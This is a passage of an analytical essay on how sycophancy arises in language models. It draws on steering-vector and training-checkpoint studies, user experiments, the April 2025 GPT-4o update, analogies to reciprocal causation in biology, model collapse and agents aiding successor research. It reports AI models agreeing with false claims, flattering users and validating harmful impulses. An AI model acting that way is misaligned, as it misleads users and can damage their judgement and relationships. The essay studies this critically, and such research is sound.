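Using one vector for sycophancy assumes that agreement and praise have the same mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this with simple arithmetic and facts that the models demonstrably knew. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement, whereas agreeing with a user who said 6 would be genuine agreement. They also added praise, such as "You are fantastic", to some of the answers, then calculated separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

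The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Strengthening the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with false claims more often, but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones or praised the user. Two smaller models gave similar results.

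So a developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with mistakes may leave its flattery intact. It is less clear what the direction for sycophantic agreement represents. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the model is about to state something it knows to be false, so the direction may partly represent falsehood rather than deference to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty and deception. Their examples of praise are also unusual because much of the praise was about the users themselves, whereas *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced.

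There is more than one way to reduce sycophancy from inside the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, extracted without any examples of sycophancy. The best of these had 68 per cent of the effect of a dedicated sycophancy vector in a Gemma model, and 98 per cent in a Qwen model. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the dedicated ones, but the paper cautions that this does not prove they work by different mechanisms.

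The mechanism also includes the text that precedes a question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was not the user's. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it, so input length did not cause the increase. Like the steering results, these findings come from experiments in which researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on the model's answers.

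### When the behaviour appears in training

For several years, the usual explanation of how sycophancy develops was that human raters reward it. The main evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which analysed a public dataset where people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. A statistical model fitted to 23 features of the answers predicted people's choices correctly for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion weights. With the other features held equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

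That result shows what the data reward, but not when models become sycophantic. The reward for agreeing is also weaker than the usual explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human choices between answers. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time. The figure was the same for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, and about 52 per cent for Community Alignment, a set collected in five countries to study differences in values.

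Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, but their figures for Chatbot Arena fit this poorly. Agreeable answers there had an advantage of 23.4 points when a user's moral claim was wrong, and 14.2 points when a factual claim was correct. In Community Alignment, agreeable answers to wrong moral claims had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. What a model learns from human feedback therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

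Checkpoints provide more direct evidence about timing. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The pushback test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their beliefs, and the model then chooses between two positions. The advice test measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

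| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
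| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Fine-tuning on example answers raised the opinion and advice scores in all three models but lowered the pushback scores, which were highest in the pretrained models. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training, in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers.

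The table supports them, with some qualifications. They report that the models fine-tuned on example answers already had at least 85 per cent of the finished models' scores. But the opinion test offers only two positions, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would presumably still match it about half the time. Measured from that 50 per cent baseline, OLMo 3 had only about 68 per cent of its final sycophancy at that stage. Most of its later rise, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Neither human preferences nor the example answers explain that rise.

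Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy vector to score the training data. In two of the three model families, example answers activated the vector about as strongly on average as preference data, but there were far more example answers. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish a cause, because they did not retrain the models without the suspect data. The representation may form long before the behaviour appears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for four personas appeared in OLMo 3 after about 0.22 per cent of training, and that these early vectors could still steer the finished model.

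Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and others played the same values down. After 1,000 steps, the first kind of instructions had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the second. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they caused much of it in released models. The rest of the evidence on development comes from observing models and data.

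### What flattery is good for, and for whom

The preprint of the Reddit study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, people rated the flattering answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

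The same people became more convinced that they had been right, by 62 per cent in the first experiment and 25 per cent in the second. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28 and 10 per cent. In a further experiment, reported in the version published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to either effect. Flattery therefore seems to benefit the company that wants users to return, but it may harm users' relationships.

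The comparison may exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to ordinary candour. In the live conversations, one version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. A chatbot that weighed each case might have done better than the second version. The experiments also measured what people intended to do and did not track whether they came back.

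These experiments test present usefulness, like the one with loudspeakers in the great tits' territories. They don't show that flattery is a selected effect, which would require that people's approval of it influenced which models developers trained, released and kept. An update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in which approval probably had that influence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

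GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

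OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

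A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Let *P* be an answer's score on the main signal, *U* its score from users, and λ the weight given to users:

*R* = (1 − λ)*P* + λ*U*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer has *P* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.5, and a flattering one has *P* = 0.6 and *U* = 0.9. At λ = 0.2 the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At λ = 0.5 the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking reverses at λ = 1/3, although neither the answers nor the users have changed.

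It is unclear how new the signal was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But OpenAI's first account says it already used such clicks to teach its models. Earlier models may have learned from them less directly.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' response. The update was therefore selected twice for being liked, first when rewards shaped its answers and then when OpenAI released it, before complaints selected against it.

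OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but its explanation that the changes "may have played a part" is still an inference. The decisive test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal, and neither account reports such a test.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests kept GPT-4o in service, but they are weaker evidence that flattery was the reason, because people missed the model for various reasons and the restored version was not the withdrawn April update.

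### A practice and its descendants

Training on approval is older than chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in early 2022 to make it follow instructions, and released ChatGPT that November. Other developers adopted the method, some with changes. One common variant trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Other variants replace human raters with AI judges.

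OpenAI still trained later models on approval after the April episode, but it said that it would change how it collected feedback and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 was one of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

Later models can also inherit the behaviour in other ways. OpenAI starts each update from a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models" before reinforcement learning begins. A newer model can therefore learn an older model's manner from its answers, as in distillation. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much of GPT-5's sycophancy came from older models' answers and how much arose again from similar rewards.

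Open models allow a partial test of inheritance. Tülu 3 was built from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1. The pretrained Llama already scored 72.1 on the opinion test, so Tülu 3 inherited part of its sycophancy. SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 do not share those weights, yet they scored 71.4 and 71.6 at the same stage. These close scores suggest a common source in the three models' training text, or a quirk of the test that affects any pretrained model. Apart from this comparison, the account of ancestry relies on published descriptions of training, and it is the least tested of the four answers.

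### Peahens, earthworms and one-way causes

Bird migration suits Mayr's distinction because migration has no effect on the winters that select for it. As Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) put it in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, nobody has to explain the tilt of the Earth's axis to explain why warblers leave.

Laland and colleagues argue that many other cases are different. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, but their preferences evolved in response to the males, and each peahen's choices depend partly on her own experience. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of their soil, and the altered soil affects selection on the organs that regulate their water. A full explanation of what selection favoured in these cases has to include how the behaviour of earlier animals helped produce that selection. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal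 causation.

They keep Mayr's distinction but argue that development has a place in evolutionary explanation. They see one-way causation as a special case in which feedback is too weak to matter, and think biologists should stop treating it as the norm. They add that Tinbergen's four questions do not remove the difficulty, because the answers depend on one another. Cultural change, for example, can count as either development or evolution, depending on perspective. The software update is a similar case, since Rahwan and colleagues discussed it under both headings.

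Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton replied in 2013 that standard theory already accounts for these cases, and that the argument for reciprocal causation relies on the distinction it criticises. Biologists had long modelled how tails and preferences evolve together. Laland and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply in their 2012 paper. They granted that such models include feedback, but objected that most leave out development, and so miss the possibility that an evolutionary change starts with what animals learn or acquire during their lives.

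Scholl and Pigliucci defend Mayr in another way. Every explanation omits some causes, and a biologist can legitimately leave out development without denying that it has effects. But they point out that the usual case for ignoring development assumes that it supplies plenty of small variations with no particular direction. If development makes some variants much more likely than others, it helps explain the outcome.

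### When the loop can be left out

The thumbs signal created reciprocal causation only if flattery changed what users later rewarded. If users' liking for flattery had stayed the same whatever the model did, it would have affected the model in one direction only, as winter affects the warbler.

Let *f* be how much a model flatters its users and *s* how strongly they reward flattery. Suppose that from one release to the next

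*f*(new) = *f* + *as* and *s*(new) = *s* + *bf*

Here *a* measures how strongly training responds to users' tastes, and *b* how strongly those tastes respond to the model. One-way selection is the case *b* = 0. If *f* starts at 0, *s* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1, then with *b* = 0 flattery reaches 1.0 after ten releases and 3.0 after thirty. With *b* = 0.1, it reaches 1.12 after ten and 8.7 after thirty. The error from ignoring the loop is therefore small at first but becomes large. The model is too simple to forecast anything, but it shows that whether an omission is legitimate can depend on the length of the period being explained.

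During a single training run on a fixed set of ratings, *b* is zero, because the model cannot change the ratings. Over a series of releases, *b* may differ from zero. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering model increased people's trust and their intention to return, and people who return will supply more of the next ratings. OpenAI wrote in its second account that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, as AI and society had "co-evolved". Experiments support the link from flattery to users, and OpenAI's account supports the link from users to training. But nobody seems to have measured whether people who get used to flattery reward it more, so the claim that the loop strengthens itself is still an inference.

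### Training on model-written text

Models also change the text that later models learn from, much as earthworms change their soil. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and co-authors described what they called model collapse in *Nature*. When each model in a series was trained on the previous model's output, rare content disappeared first, and the later models eventually produced nonsense.

A model that learns only how often each word occurs shows the first stage. Suppose that it writes *N* words and the next model trains on those alone. A word with frequency *p* is missing from the sample with probability

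(1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

For a word that occurs once in a thousand, and a sample of 1,000 words, this is about 37 per cent. A missing word can never return, because no later model has seen it. Let diversity *D* be the chance that two words drawn at random are different. After *t* generations, its expected value is

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0) · (1 − 1/*N*)*ᵗ*

With 1,000 words per generation, about 14 per cent of the diversity is left after 2,000 generations. The same equation describes drift in a population of genes.

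Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in 2024 that real datasets usually grow, because developers add new text without throwing away the old. They proved that in a simple statistical model the error then stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow, and they found in experiments that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in language models. The word model gives a similar result. If the pool already contains *k* batches of *N* words, one more batch makes up only 1/(*k* + 1) of the new pool, and the expected loss of diversity in that step is

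1 / (*N*(*k* + 1)²)

These losses total at most about 0.645/*N*. With batches of 1,000 words, that is less than 0.1 per cent, even after infinitely many generations.

So whether this loop is destructive depends on whether new text replaces old text or is added to it. Neither calculation includes selection, but people choose which model-written text to publish, and developers choose what to train on. If they prefer agreeable answers, sycophancy could spread through the data while the variety of words hardly changes. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on example answers raises opinion and advice scores, though they did not test whether earlier models' answers caused the increase.

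### Models that help build their successors

In a third loop, models take part in the research that produces later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Researchers changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement.

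Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

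Figures from Anthropic suggest the same. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, by a measure that partly relies on Claude's own ratings. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate and judged, without a controlled experiment, that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

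This loop matters most for Scholl and Pigliucci's argument. A model that proposes changes to its successor supplies directed variation, as language models do in architecture search. An explanation of GPT-6.2 Astra's design that omits what earlier models could do leaves out a cause of both variation and selection. People still choose the goals and can interrupt the process, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April update. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

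These cases support Laland and colleagues' view that feedback matters often, at least for AI. Assuming that a model's behaviour leaves the conditions of later training unchanged is a poor default. Models have no barrier like the one between an animal's body and its germ line, and companies can turn a behaviour into training data within weeks. Because animals differ from models in these ways, these cases can't show how common such feedback is in animals.

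Dickins and Barton are right that none of this needs a new kind of causation. Ordinary equations describe model collapse, and if we give every version a date, each loop becomes a chain, as when one model's answers affect its users and their ratings affect the next model. Mayr's two kinds of question remain distinct for each version. Under Scholl and Pigliucci's standard, applied case by case, leaving out the feedback is reasonable when explaining one training run on fixed data, but not when explaining a series of models that learn from their users, train on each other's text and help design each other.

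Researchers could directly measure the strength of the feedback for flattery, *b*, by randomly assigning people to use a flattering or a candid chatbot for several weeks, then asking both groups to rate the same new answers. If the people who used the flattering chatbot rated flattering answers higher than the other group did, *b* would be greater than zero.
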